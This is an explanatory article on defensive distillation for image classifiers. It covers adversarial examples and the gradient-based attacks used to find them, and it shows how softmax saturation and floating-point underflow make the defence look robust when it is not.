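# Gradient masking in defensive distillation: why a defence can look robust when it is not

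## Adversarial examples and the gradients used to find them

Defensive distillation is a way of training an image classifier, meant to stop small, deliberate changes to an image from altering the class it is assigned. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed it in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, and the attacks known at the time almost always failed against networks trained this way. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, then built attacks that succeeded on every image they tried. The older attacks use gradients to decide how to change an image, and distillation had reduced those gradients to zero without removing the nearby inputs that fool the network. Researchers call this gradient masking. Understanding how it happened requires knowing how a classifier gets from pixels to a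 class, and how an attacker uses gradients to change that class.

### From pixels to a predicted class

A classifier takes in an image as a list of numbers $x$, one per pixel, usually between 0 and 1. MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits on which much of this research ran, has images of 28 × 28 pixels, so $x$ holds 784 numbers and there are ten classes. The network's layers turn $x$ into one score per class. These scores are the logits, $Z(x)$. The last layer, the softmax, converts them into probabilities $F(x)$ that sum to 1:

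$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) used in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* to train small networks on the outputs of large ones. Ordinarily $T$ is 1, and a higher value spreads the probability more evenly. For three classes with logits 5, 2 and 0, the probabilities are 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006 at $T = 1$, and 0.426, 0.316 and 0.258 at $T = 10$. The temperature only divides the logits, so a softmax at temperature $T$ gives the same output as an ordinary softmax on logits $T$ times smaller.

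The predicted class is the one with the highest probability. Since the exponential is increasing, this is also the class with the largest logit, whatever the temperature. An attacker who wants a different class therefore has to raise another logit above that of the original class. The logit margin is the original class's logit minus the largest other logit, and the predicted class changes when this margin drops below zero.

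The softmax does matter for the loss, the number that training tries to make small. For an image with correct class $y$, the cross-entropy loss is

$$\mathrm{loss}(x, y) = -\log F(x)_y$$

It is close to zero when the network gives the correct class a probability near 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls. In the three-class example at $T = 1$, the loss is 0.05 if the first class is correct and 5.05 if the third is. (When the label is itself a set of probabilities $Y$, as in distillation, the loss becomes $-\sum_i Y_i \log F(x)_i$.)

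### Adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images that a network misclassifies even though they differ almost imperceptibly from images it classifies correctly. They found such images for every network and every sample they tested.

Whether a small change to an image causes an error depends mainly on the direction of the change, and a random direction almost never causes one. On one small MNIST network, adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (root mean square, on the 0-to-1 scale) reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors on the same network, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5% of images.

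An attack is targeted if the attacker picks a wrong class $t$ in advance and looks for a nearby $x'$ that the network assigns to $t$. It is untargeted if any wrong class will do. Targeted attacks are harder. Carlini and Wagner point out that an attacker can turn a targeted attack into an untargeted one by running it for every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original input.

"Nearby" needs a measure of distance. The literature mostly uses three:

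- $L_0$ counts the pixels that differ, however much each one changes.
- $L_2$ is ordinary Euclidean distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)^2}$.
- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel, $\max_i |x_i - x'_i|$.

Turning one MNIST pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 under $L_0$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an $L_0$ distance of 784, an $L_2$ distance of 2.8 and an $L_\infty$ distance of 0.1. Because a change can be tiny on one measure and as large as possible on another, a claim that a network resists small changes is hard to interpret without knowing the measure. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that none of the three matches human perception exactly.

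Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one made with full knowledge of the system, and a black-box attack as one made with little or none, perhaps only the ability to submit inputs and see the answers. Few real attackers have white-box access, but researchers assume it to test how a system holds up in the worst case. Szegedy and colleagues noticed that many adversarial examples made on one network also fool others, a property now known as transfer. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) showed how black-box attackers can use this property. The attacker trains a substitute network, crafts adversarial examples with full access to the substitute, and uses them on the original.

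### What an attacker reads from a gradient

During training, an algorithm holds the images fixed and computes how the loss would respond to a change in each of the network's weights. An attacker with white-box access does the reverse, holding the weights fixed and differentiating with respect to the pixels. The result, $\nabla_x\,\mathrm{loss}(x, y)$, has one entry per pixel, and entry $i$ gives the rate at which the loss rises as pixel $i$ gets brighter. For a small change $\delta$,

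$$\mathrm{loss}(x + \delta, y) \approx \mathrm{loss}(x, y) + \sum_i \delta_i \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{loss}}{\partial x_i}$$

Brightening the pixels with positive gradient entries and darkening those with negative ones raises the loss on the correct class. A single backward pass through the network computes all 784 entries, one per pixel. Without it, the attacker would have to change each pixel slightly in turn and rerun the network each time.

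Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed why following the gradient works so much better than adding random noise. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixels, with weights of average magnitude $m$. If the attacker moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$. With 784 pixels and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is about 78 times the average weight, although no pixel has moved by more than a tenth of its range. With random noise, the positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks behave linearly enough for the same method to work.

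The gradient of the loss combines all classes into one number per pixel. To see the classes separately, an attacker can compute the Jacobian, the table of derivatives $\partial F(x)_j / \partial x_i$ for every class $j$ and pixel $i$, which has 7,840 entries for MNIST. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, call it the forward derivative and illustrate it on a toy network with two inputs, trained to compute the logical AND. The network's output is 0.11 at the input (1, 0.37) and 0.95 at (1, 0.43). The derivative with respect to the second input has a sharp spike along the boundary between the two answers and is small wherever either input is close to 0.

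They drew two lessons from the plot. The first, that an attacker should concentrate on features with large derivatives, is sound. The second, that regions with small derivatives are "more immune to adversarial manipulations", is less certain, because a derivative describes the slope at a single point, and a surface that is flat there can drop steeply a short distance away. The flat regions in the toy network did lie further from the boundary, but the definition of a derivative doesn't guarantee this in other networks.

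### Three early attacks

Szegedy and colleagues treated the search as an optimisation problem. For a target class $t$ they looked for the image $x'$ that minimises

$$c\,\|x - x'\|_2^2 + \mathrm{loss}(x', t), \qquad x' \in [0,1]^n$$

The first term keeps $x'$ close to the original and the second pulls it towards the target class. The attack minimises their sum with L-BFGS, the general-purpose gradient-based algorithm it is named after. The constant $c$ balances the two terms. If it is too large, the class never changes, and if it is too small, the image changes more than it has to. The attacker therefore runs the optimisation for several values of $c$ and keeps the successful $x'$ that is closest to the original. This is slow, and because a network's loss surface has many local minima, the result only approximates the closest adversarial example.

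The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues replaces the search with one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\mathrm{loss}(x, y)\big)$$

Every pixel moves by the same amount $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with the target class and subtracts the step instead of adding it. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, this one step caused error rates of 99.9% on a simple softmax classifier and 89.4% on a stronger network. Goodfellow and colleagues derived the step under a limit on the largest change to any pixel, which makes it an $L_\infty$ attack, although the distillation paper by Papernot and colleagues describes it as minimising Euclidean distance.

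The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), from the paper with the AND network, changes few pixels but changes them a lot, so its natural measure is $L_0$. It gives each pixel a score for the target class $t$:

$$S(x,t)[i] = \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} \cdot \Big|\sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\Big|$$

The score is zero if brightening the pixel would lower the target class's output or raise the sum of the other classes' outputs. In practice the attack scores pixels in pairs, since one pixel can compensate for a flaw in the other. It sets the best pair to full brightness, recomputes the Jacobian and repeats this until the network outputs $t$ or the number of altered pixels reaches a limit. On MNIST, Papernot and colleagues reached the chosen class in 97.1% of attempts and altered 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 out of 784.

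An attacker can compute these derivatives from the probabilities $F$ or from the logits $Z$, and Carlini and Wagner call the two versions JSMA-F and JSMA-Z. Probabilities sum to 1, so whatever the target class gains the other classes lose, and the two factors in the score are always equal in size. Logits have no fixed sum, so the two factors can differ. Both versions still work on undefended networks. In Carlini and Wagner's tests with randomly chosen targets, each succeeded every time, changing on average 45 pixels (JSMA-F) and 56 pixels (JSMA-Z) on MNIST, and 110 and 58 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Tests on undefended networks would therefore have given little reason to worry about which layer the gradient came from.

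### The two steps of an attack

In their distillation paper, Papernot and colleagues set out a common scheme for attacks of this kind:

1. Direction sensitivity estimation. Work out how strongly the network's output responds to each input feature in the neighbourhood of the current image.
2. Perturbation selection. Use those sensitivities to decide which features to change, and in which direction.

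The attacker then runs the altered image through the network. The attack succeeds if the network assigns the image to the target class. Otherwise, the attacker repeats both steps on the altered image until the attack succeeds or the total change gets too large.

FGSM computes sensitivities from the gradient of the loss and then changes every pixel. JSMA computes them from the Jacobian and changes the two pixels with the best joint score. Papernot and colleagues illustrate the scheme with only these two attacks, but L-BFGS also fits it, since each iteration computes a gradient and then picks a step. A later survey, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018), uses the scheme to describe test-time attacks in general.

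The rule for selecting pixels uses no information about the network except the computed sensitivities, so if those are wrong, it selects the wrong pixels. If they are all exactly zero, the sign function in FGSM returns zero for every pixel and the image is unchanged. Repeating the process does not help, because the next round starts from the same image and computes the same zeros. The attacker sees only that the class did not change, which also happens when no adversarial example is within reach.

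### Robustness

Papernot and colleagues gave a formal definition of the property that a defence should improve. For a single input $X$, take the size of the smallest change that alters the predicted class:

$$\Delta_{adv}(X, F) = \min_{\delta X} \{\, \|\delta X\| : F(X + \delta X) \neq F(X) \,\}$$

where the inequality compares the predicted classes and the norm is whichever distance suits the problem. One can picture a disc around $X$ that reaches out to the nearest adversarial example, with $\Delta_{adv}$ as its radius. The robustness of the network is the average radius over inputs drawn from the distribution $\mu$ that the network is meant to classify:

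$$\rho_{adv}(F) = E_{X \sim \mu}\big[\Delta_{adv}(X, F)\big]$$

A network that gave the same answer to everything would score perfectly, so robustness is only worth having together with accuracy.

Robustness depends on where the class boundaries lie, whether or not anybody has a method for finding them, so neither formula involves a gradient or an attack. For a linear classifier with two classes, it is the distance from $X$ to the dividing plane. For a deep network, the minimum is very hard to compute, and Carlini and Wagner describe two ways to bound it instead. The first is to prove that no change below a certain size alters the class, which gives a lower bound on $\Delta_{adv}$, though the attempts they knew of all relied on approximations. The second is to run an attack. Any adversarial example it finds gives an upper bound on $\Delta_{adv}$, because the smallest change cannot be larger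 than one that already works. A better attack gives a tighter bound, but an attack that finds nothing gives neither an upper nor a lower bound.

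## Defensive distillation and the evidence offered for it in 2015

Papernot and colleagues adapted their defence from distillation, which Hinton and colleagues had designed to transfer what a large network, or a group of networks, has learned to a small network that needs less computation to run. Ordinary training uses hard labels, which give the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. In distillation, the small network trains on soft labels, which are the probabilities that the large network computes for each image.

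Soft labels contain information about which classes resemble each other. On MNIST, for example, a network might give one handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. Probabilities this small hardly affect the cross-entropy loss, so Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature until the differences were large enough to learn from. The small network trains at the same high temperature and runs at temperature 1 afterwards.

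This worked well for compression. A small network trained on hard labels alone made 146 errors on the MNIST test set. When also trained to match a large network's soft labels at $T = 20$, it made 74, close to the large network's 67. In another test, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected its bias against 3s, it classified 98.6% of the 3s in the test set correctly. It had learned about 3s only from the probabilities the large network gave that class for images of other digits.

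### The defensive procedure

Papernot and colleagues kept the soft labels and the high temperature but gave up the compression, so both networks have the same architecture. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network $F$ at a high temperature $T$ on the training images and their hard labels.
2. Run $F$ on every training image, still at temperature $T$, and record the probabilities $F(X)$.
3. Train a second network $F^d$, also at temperature $T$, on the same images with the recorded probabilities as labels.
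4. Set the temperature of $F^d$ to 1 and use it to classify new images.

The defender can then discard $F$. Distillation requires a second training run, but classifying an image takes no longer than before. The defender doesn't need to generate adversarial examples, so the training is not tied to a particular attack.

Papernot and colleagues required a defence to change the architecture as little as possible, preserve accuracy, keep the classifier fast, and protect against adversarial examples fairly close to the training data. They ruled out weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, because it lowers accuracy. They also objected to methods that penalise large derivatives during training, partly because these slow training and partly because limiting the response to infinitesimal changes "only provides constraints very near training examples". The second objection is also relevant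 to their own defence, since one of their main arguments for distillation was that it makes derivatives smaller.

### Why the authors expected it to work

Papernot and colleagues presented their analysis as an initial step for others to build on, not as a definitive argument. They began with the soft labels. Training with a hard label pushes the network towards complete confidence in the correct class, even on an ambiguous image. Their example of such an image was a badly written 7 that looks like a 1, for which $F$ outputs a probability of 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1.

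If $F^d$ trains on the hard label, raising its probability for the class 7 from 0.6 to 0.9 reduces its loss from 0.51 to 0.11. If it trains on the soft label, the same change increases its loss from 0.67 to 0.98, and the loss is lowest at 0.6. Papernot and colleagues argued that training on soft labels stops the network from fitting too tightly to its training images, so it should generalise better to the inputs around them, where adversarial examples lie.

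They also noticed a complication. The cross-entropy loss on soft labels splits into two terms,

$$-\sum_i F(X)_i \log F^d(X)_i = H(F(X)) + \mathrm{KL}\big(F(X)\,\|\,F^d(X)\big)$$

The entropy $H$ depends only on the first network. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the second network's probabilities are from the first's, and is zero only when they are equal. Ideal training would therefore make $F^d$ a copy of $F$. Papernot and colleagues replied that real training is approximate and uses a finite number of images, and that in their experiments $F^d$ resisted attacks better than $F$. Imperfect training can explain why the networks differ, but not why the copy would be more robust than the original.

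A result from Hinton and colleagues makes the difficulty more concrete. They showed that at high temperatures, the derivative of the distillation loss with respect to the second network's logit $z_i$ is approximately

$$\frac{1}{NT^2}(z_i - v_i)$$

where $N$ is the number of classes, $v_i$ is the first network's logit for the same class, and each network's logits average zero. Training pulls every logit towards its counterpart in the first network. Since the predicted class depends only on which logit is largest, a network that matched them all would have the same class boundaries and exactly the same robustness.

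The next argument concerned the Jacobian, the table of derivatives from which JSMA chooses its pixels. Papernot and colleagues differentiated the softmax at temperature $T$. Written in terms of the probabilities, their result for class $i$ and pixel $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial F(X)_i}{\partial X_j} = \frac{F(X)_i}{T}\left(\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial X_j} - \sum_l F(X)_l\,\frac{\partial z_l}{\partial X_j}\right)$$

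The temperature appears in the Jacobian as a factor of $1/T$ and again inside the probabilities. Take three classes with logits 5, 2 and 0, and a pixel that raises the first logit at a rate of 1 and does not affect the others. The derivative of the first probability is 0.051 at $T = 1$, 0.024 at $T = 10$ and 0.002 at $T = 100$. Papernot and colleagues concluded from the formula that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature reduces the size of every entry in the Jacobian, but this is not always true. With logits of 50, 20 and 0, the same derivative rises from about $10^{-13}$ at $T = 1$ to 0.005 at $T = 10$.

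Even where the conclusion holds, it applies to the network at its training temperature. The attacker faces the network at temperature 1, where the factor $1/T$ has no effect. Papernot and colleagues supposed that the reduced sensitivity "is encoded in the weights during training" and persists when the network is in use, because lowering the temperature changes neither the weights nor the ranking of the classes. They wrote that this explanation matched their experiments but that "further formal analysis is needed", which they planned for future work. Carlini and Wagner tested the reasoning in 2016 by measuring the logits of a distilled network.

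Papernot and colleagues also drew on learning theory. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had proved that a learning method generalises if it nearly minimises the loss on its training data and is stable, meaning that replacing one training example barely changes the loss on any input. Papernot and colleagues argued that distillation is stable because, with a suitable temperature, two training sets that differ in one image produce nearly identical soft labels. They conceded that they had not strictly proved that a distilled network generalises better than an ordinary one. Even a proof would not have established robustness, because the theorem concerns new inputs from the same distribution as the training data, and they had pointed out that adversarial examples need not come from that distribution.

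### How they tested it

The experiments used two networks, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, whose 60,000 images fall into ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. Both networks had nine layers: two convolutional layers and a pooling layer, the same three again, two fully connected layers, and a softmax layer. The CIFAR-10 network had more units in each layer. Without distillation, the MNIST network classified 99.51% of its test images correctly and the CIFAR-10 network 80.95%.

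Papernot and colleagues used the JSMA attack on 100 test images picked at random from each dataset. They tried to make the network classify each image as each of the nine wrong classes, which gave 900 attempts per model. An attempt failed if the network still did not output the target class after the attack had changed 112 features. A feature is one pixel in MNIST and one colour component of a pixel in CIFAR-10. The attack set each chosen feature to 1 on MNIST, the brightest possible value, and to 2 on CIFAR-10, where the preprocessed values ran from −2.22 to 2.62.

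The limit of 112 came from a study of human perception in the earlier paper on JSMA. Papernot and colleagues recruited participants through Mechanical Turk and showed them digits with varying numbers of altered pixels. When the attack had changed fewer than 112 of the 784 pixels (14.29%), people named the digit correctly about 90% of the time, compared with 95.3% for unaltered digits. Above that, the rate dropped to 71%. This gives the limit some basis for MNIST. The limit is much stricter for CIFAR-10, where 112 is only 3.6% of the 3,072 features in an image, but the attack still produced the target class in about 90% of attempts on the undefended network.

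In the JSMA paper, Papernot and colleagues computed the attack's derivatives from the logits, because the softmax produced extreme derivative values that made the attack less accurate. When they evaluated the distilled networks, they used the softmax probabilities instead, a version of the attack called JSMA-F. They told Carlini and Wagner about this change, and the two recorded it in a footnote to *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016).

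### Attack success and accuracy

The attack's success rate fell steeply as the training temperature rose. Every distilled network in the table ran at temperature 1 during the attack.

| Training temperature | Attack success on CIFAR-10 (%) | Attack success on MNIST (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 87.89 | 95.89 |
| 1 | 92.78 | 91 |
| 2 | 87.67 | 82.23 |
| 5 | 67 | 24.67 |
| 10 | 47.56 | 6.78 |
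| 20 | 18.23 | 1.34 |
| 30 | 13.23 | 1.44 |
| 40 | 9.34 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 6.23 | 1.45 |
| 100 | 5.11 | 0.45 |

These figures come from Papernot and colleagues' table. For CIFAR-10 at $T = 20$, they report a fall from 89.9% to 16.76% in the text, but from 87.89% to 18.23% in the table. The discrepancy is too small to affect the overall result.

On MNIST at $T = 100$, the attack reached only 4 of its 900 targets, compared with 863 on the undefended network. The small changes in success rate above $T = 20$ mean little, since 1.45% is 13 targets and 0.45% is 4. On CIFAR-10 the success rate fell more slowly, and the attack still reached 46 targets at $T = 100$.

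Distillation at $T = 1$ barely helped. It lowered the attack's success rate on MNIST by about five percentage points, and on CIFAR-10 the attack succeeded slightly more often than on the undefended network. Training a second network on the first one's probabilities was therefore not enough. This does not quite refute the argument from soft labels, because at $T = 1$ a confident network's probabilities are nearly the same as hard labels and contain little information about the other classes.

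Papernot and colleagues tried to separate the effect of informative labels from the effect of merely softer ones. They trained the MNIST network with fixed targets of 0.9 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others, a technique called label smoothing. These targets are the same for every image of a class, so they contain no information about which digits look alike. JSMA still succeeded in 86% of attempts, and they attributed distillation's much better result to the relative information in its soft labels. They did not report the temperature at which they trained the smoothed network. If it was 1, the smoothed and distilled networks differed in temperature as well as in labels, and either difference could explain the result.

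The authors attributed the levelling off of the curves to the first network's probabilities, which approach $1/N$ as the temperature rises, or 0.1 with ten classes. The highest probability that the CIFAR-10 network gave to any class averaged 0.72 at $T = 1$, 0.14 at $T = 20$ and 0.11 at $T = 40$. Raising the temperature further could hardly make the labels any flatter.

The defence had little effect on accuracy. At $T = 20$, the MNIST network classified 99.05% of the test images correctly, down from 99.51%, and the CIFAR-10 network improved from 80.95% to 81.39%. Across all temperatures, accuracy fell by less than 1.28 percentage points on MNIST and by at most 1.37 on CIFAR-10. Papernot and colleagues suggested $T = 20$ as a good compromise for MNIST.

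Distilled networks were also more confident. On CIFAR-10, the average probability that the network gave its predicted class, counting wrong predictions as zero, rose from 71.85% at $T = 1$ to 81.06% at $T = 20$. On MNIST this average was already near 99%, which left no room for a comparison. The 2015 paper presented the CIFAR-10 increase as a benefit. It also reported that the gradients available to an attacker had shrunk by factors of more than $10^{30}$, and presented this as a sign that the network had become smoother.

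### The measured rise in robustness

Success rates depend on the limit of 112 features, so Papernot and colleagues also estimated robustness. They could not compute the smallest change for each image exactly, so they ran JSMA on all 10,000 test images with each of the nine possible targets, counted the features it altered, and kept the lowest count for each image.

On MNIST, the average rose from 1.55% of the features without distillation to 13.79% at $T = 20$, an increase of 790%. (The opening summary of their evaluation gives 14.08%.) On CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.39% to 2.56% at $T = 50$, an increase of 556%. The authors observed that changing 13.79% of the features is enough to alter what a human would see in the image or to set off an anomaly detector.

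The MNIST figure is hard to interpret as a distance. It corresponds to about 108 pixels, just below the 112-pixel limit at which an attempt counted as a failure in the earlier tests. At this temperature, JSMA missed nearly 99% of its targets, and the paper does not explain how failed attempts were counted in the average. If each was recorded at the limit, the average consists mostly of failures and would have been close to 112 however close the nearest adversarial examples were. The 790% increase could therefore reflect either a more robust network or a less effective attack.

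### Adaptive attackers and untested attacks

Papernot and colleagues considered whether an attacker could adapt. They argued that defensive distillation would not start an arms race, because the existing attacks were "designed to be approximately optimal regardless of the targeted model". They wrote that it was not clear how attackers who knew about the defence could exploit that knowledge. They added that higher confidence across much of the input space should make a distilled network strictly better.

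The premise about optimal attacks was weak, at least for the attack Papernot and colleagues had used. Their JSMA paper had described the algorithm as a "best-first heuristic search without backtracking". It never reverses a choice, and it is not guaranteed to find an adversarial example when one exists, or to find one that is nearly as close to the original input as possible.

The authors were more cautious about attacks they had not run. They wrote that distillation could still be vulnerable to L-BFGS, FGSM and genetic algorithms, which modify images by repeated random variation and selection. They left other distance measures to future work. Some indirect evidence on FGSM came from David Warde-Farley and Ian Goodfellow, who had tested label smoothing after reading an early version of the distillation paper and found that it gave partial protection. Papernot and colleagues thought distillation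 would probably help too.

The authors also reported no test of transfer, in which adversarial examples crafted on an undefended network are submitted to a distilled one. They knew that attackers could craft examples on a network of their own, and they gave this as a reason for assuming that the attacker has access to the defended network. A transfer test would have been useful because distillation does not affect the gradients used to craft these examples.

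### The follow-up of July 2016

Papernot and colleagues presented the defence at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2016. They stated on their closing slide that distillation "significantly reduces attack success" and makes models smoother, with little overhead and an acceptable effect on accuracy. Two months later, in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported results for FGSM, one of the attacks the original paper had not tested.

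They repeated the MNIST set-up and attacked all 10,000 test images using FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.3$. The attack succeeded on 88.03% of the images against the undefended network. They then trained distilled networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. The success rate fell as the temperature increased, to below 1.5% at $T = 100$.

The new result came from a sample a hundred times larger than before. It also suggested that the defence did not depend on one way of altering an image, since FGSM changes every pixel and JSMA only a few. But FGSM and JSMA-F both start with a derivative that passes through the softmax, so a fault in that derivative would have stopped both attacks.

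Carlini and Wagner described the initial analysis of defensive distillation as "very promising" and counted the method among the very few defences that seemed to offer strong security. They also broke the defence, first in a short paper in July 2016, the same month as the FGSM results, and then with stronger attacks published in August. Papernot and McDaniel (2017) acknowledged in *Extending Defensive Distillation* that attackers could evade the original method.

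## How distillation drives the gradient to zero

A distilled network trains at a high temperature and runs at temperature 1. Its logits grow during training to make up for the high temperature, and they stay large when the defender lowers the temperature. The softmax then gives probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that its derivatives are too small for the computer to store. Carlini and Wagner gave this explanation in a short paper in July 2016.

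Suppose a network has three classes, A, B and C, and gives an image the logits 6, 0 and −1, and so predicts A. Raising one input feature by $h$ changes the logits to $6 - 40h$, $20h$ and $-1$. A and B tie when $6 - 40h = 20h$, so at $h = 0.1$. For any larger $h$, the network predicts B.

### Training at temperature T makes the logits grow

During training, the softmax divides every logit by $T$. The cross-entropy loss pushes the probability of the correct class towards 1, and reaching the same probability at $T = 100$ requires logits 100 times further apart than at $T = 1$.

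The network can easily produce such logits. The layer that computes them is linear, so multiplying its weights and biases by 100 multiplies every logit by 100. At $T = 100$, the softmax divides out this factor and returns exactly the probabilities that the unscaled network gave at $T = 1$. A network can therefore reach any loss at temperature $T$ that it can reach at temperature 1, with logits $T$ times larger.

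This argument applies directly to the teacher, the network that trains on hard labels. The distilled network trains at the same temperature to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, so it needs logits of about the same size.

Carlini and Wagner checked the prediction on MNIST by adding up the absolute values of the ten logits for each image (the $L_1$ norm). The sum averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at $T = 100$, about 83 times as large. The standard deviations were 6.4 and 457, so the size of the logits varied widely from image to image in both networks.

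Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, found a smaller increase. They trained a network to tell apart two MNIST digits, which let them plot each test image's two logits in two dimensions. After distillation at $T = 30$, the logits were roughly 15 times larger than without it.

"About $T$ times larger" is thus only a rough rule. One plausible reason is that training starts from small weights and stops after a fixed number of passes through the data. Dividing the logits by $T$ also divides the gradient that reaches them by $T$, which slows their growth. The exact factor matters little, because the softmax depends on it exponentially.

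If the growth of the logits is what stops the attacks, the defence shouldn't need two networks. Katzir and Elovici tested this on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by training a single network at a high temperature, without distillation, and then setting the temperature to 1. They report that it was about as accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as a distilled network. This fits Papernot and colleagues' finding that distillation at $T = 1$, which uses the second network but not the high temperature, barely helped.

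### Running at temperature 1 saturates the softmax

Suppose distillation at $T = 100$ has multiplied every logit in the example by exactly 100. The logits are now 600, 0 and −100, and raising the feature by $h$ changes them to $600 - 4000h$, $2000h$ and $-100$. A and B still tie at $h = 0.1$, because the factor of 100 appears on both sides of the equation and cancels. The distilled network therefore has the same class boundary as the ordinary one, at the same distance from the image.

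At $T = 100$ the two networks also give the same probabilities, 0.9966 for A, 0.0025 for B and 0.0009 for C. At temperature 1 the distilled network's softmax uses the undivided logits, so the probability of B falls to $e^{-600}$, or about $2.65 \times 10^{-261}$, and that of C to about $10^{-304}$. A has the remaining probability.

This state is called saturation. Carlini and Wagner describe a ten-class case in which nine classes each receive a tiny probability $\epsilon$ and the predicted class receives $1 - 9\epsilon$. The softmax has in effect become a hard maximum, which gives 1 to the largest logit and 0 to the others.

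### The derivative of a saturated softmax

An attack that starts from the probabilities needs to know how they respond to the logits. Write $p_i$ for the probability of class $i$ at temperature 1. Differentiating it with respect to the logit of class $j$, by the quotient rule, gives $p_i(1 - p_i)$ when $i$ and $j$ are the same class and $-p_i p_j$ when they are not. A single formula covers both cases:

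$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_j} = p_i(\delta_{ij} - p_j)$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise.

Saturation makes all these derivatives small. If the predicted class has probability $1 - \epsilon$, the derivative of that probability with respect to the class's own logit is $(1-\epsilon)\epsilon$. Every other derivative has as a factor the probability of a class other than the predicted one, which is at most $\epsilon$, so none of them can exceed $\epsilon$ in size. In the example, the largest derivative is 0.0034 in the ordinary network and about $2.65 \times 10^{-261}$ in the distilled network.

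To find the derivative with respect to the input feature, the chain rule multiplies the derivative for each logit by the rate at which the feature changes that logit, then adds the products. This is the Jacobian formula of Papernot and colleagues with $T = 1$. For class B in the ordinary network, the only non-zero terms are 0.049 from raising B's logit and 0.098 from lowering A's, so the derivative is about 0.15. In the distilled network, the same calculation gives $6000 \times 2.65 \times 10^{-261}$, or about $1.6 \times 10^{-257}$.

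The distilled network's logits respond 100 times more strongly to the feature, which by itself would make the derivative larger. But when the logits grow by a factor of $k$, the derivative becomes approximately $60k\,e^{-6k}$, and the exponential soon shrinks faster than $k$ grows. The table shows the result at temperature 1.

| Logits multiplied by | Derivative of B's probability | Result in 32-bit arithmetic | Result in 64-bit arithmetic |
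|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | non-zero | non-zero |
| 5 | $3 \times 10^{-11}$ | non-zero | non-zero |
| 10 | $5 \times 10^{-24}$ | non-zero | non-zero |
| 20 | $9 \times 10^{-50}$ | zero | non-zero |
| 100 | $2 \times 10^{-257}$ | zero | non-zero |
| 150 | $10^{-387}$ | zero | zero |

With the softmax at $T = 100$, the derivative in the distilled network returns to 0.15, because the probabilities are then the same as the ordinary network's and the factor $1/T$ cancels the hundredfold increase in the slopes of the logits.

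The derivative is tiny at the original image but becomes large near the boundary. At $h = 0.1$, where A and B tie, the distilled network's derivative at temperature 1 is 1,500, compared with about 15 for the ordinary network. B's probability in the distilled network rises from 1% to 99% over a change of about 0.0015 in the feature, while the same rise in the ordinary network takes a change of about 0.17.

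Gradients also become small in ordinary networks, though the effect is milder. Carlini and Wagner found that the gradient of one probability-based objective averaged about one millionth ($2^{-20}$) near the original images and about one half ($2^{-1}$) at the closest adversarial examples.

### From very small to exactly zero

FGSM takes only the sign of each gradient entry, so it can still use a derivative as small as $10^{-257}$. The attack fails because of underflow, the rounding of a very small number to zero.

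Neural networks usually run in 32-bit arithmetic, which is faster than 64-bit arithmetic on graphics processors. The 32-bit format stores positive numbers at full precision down to about $1.2 \times 10^{-38}$ and less precisely down to about $10^{-45}$. Anything well below that becomes zero. In 64-bit arithmetic the corresponding limits are about $10^{-308}$ and $10^{-324}$. The distilled network's derivative of $1.6 \times 10^{-257}$ is therefore zero in 32-bit arithmetic but not in 64-bit.

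An attacker working in 32-bit arithmetic computes a gradient of zero for most of the way to the boundary. Since $e^{-88}$ is about $10^{-38}$, B's probability becomes large enough to store at full precision only when its logit is within about 88 of A's. In the example, this happens at about $h = 0.085$, and the class changes at $h = 0.1$.

Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) explain in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* that rounding causes problems well before underflow does. Floating-point numbers are much closer together near 0 than near 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, a number as small as $10^{-38}$ is distinct from 0, but adding a positive number below about $10^{-7}$ to 1 gives exactly 1.

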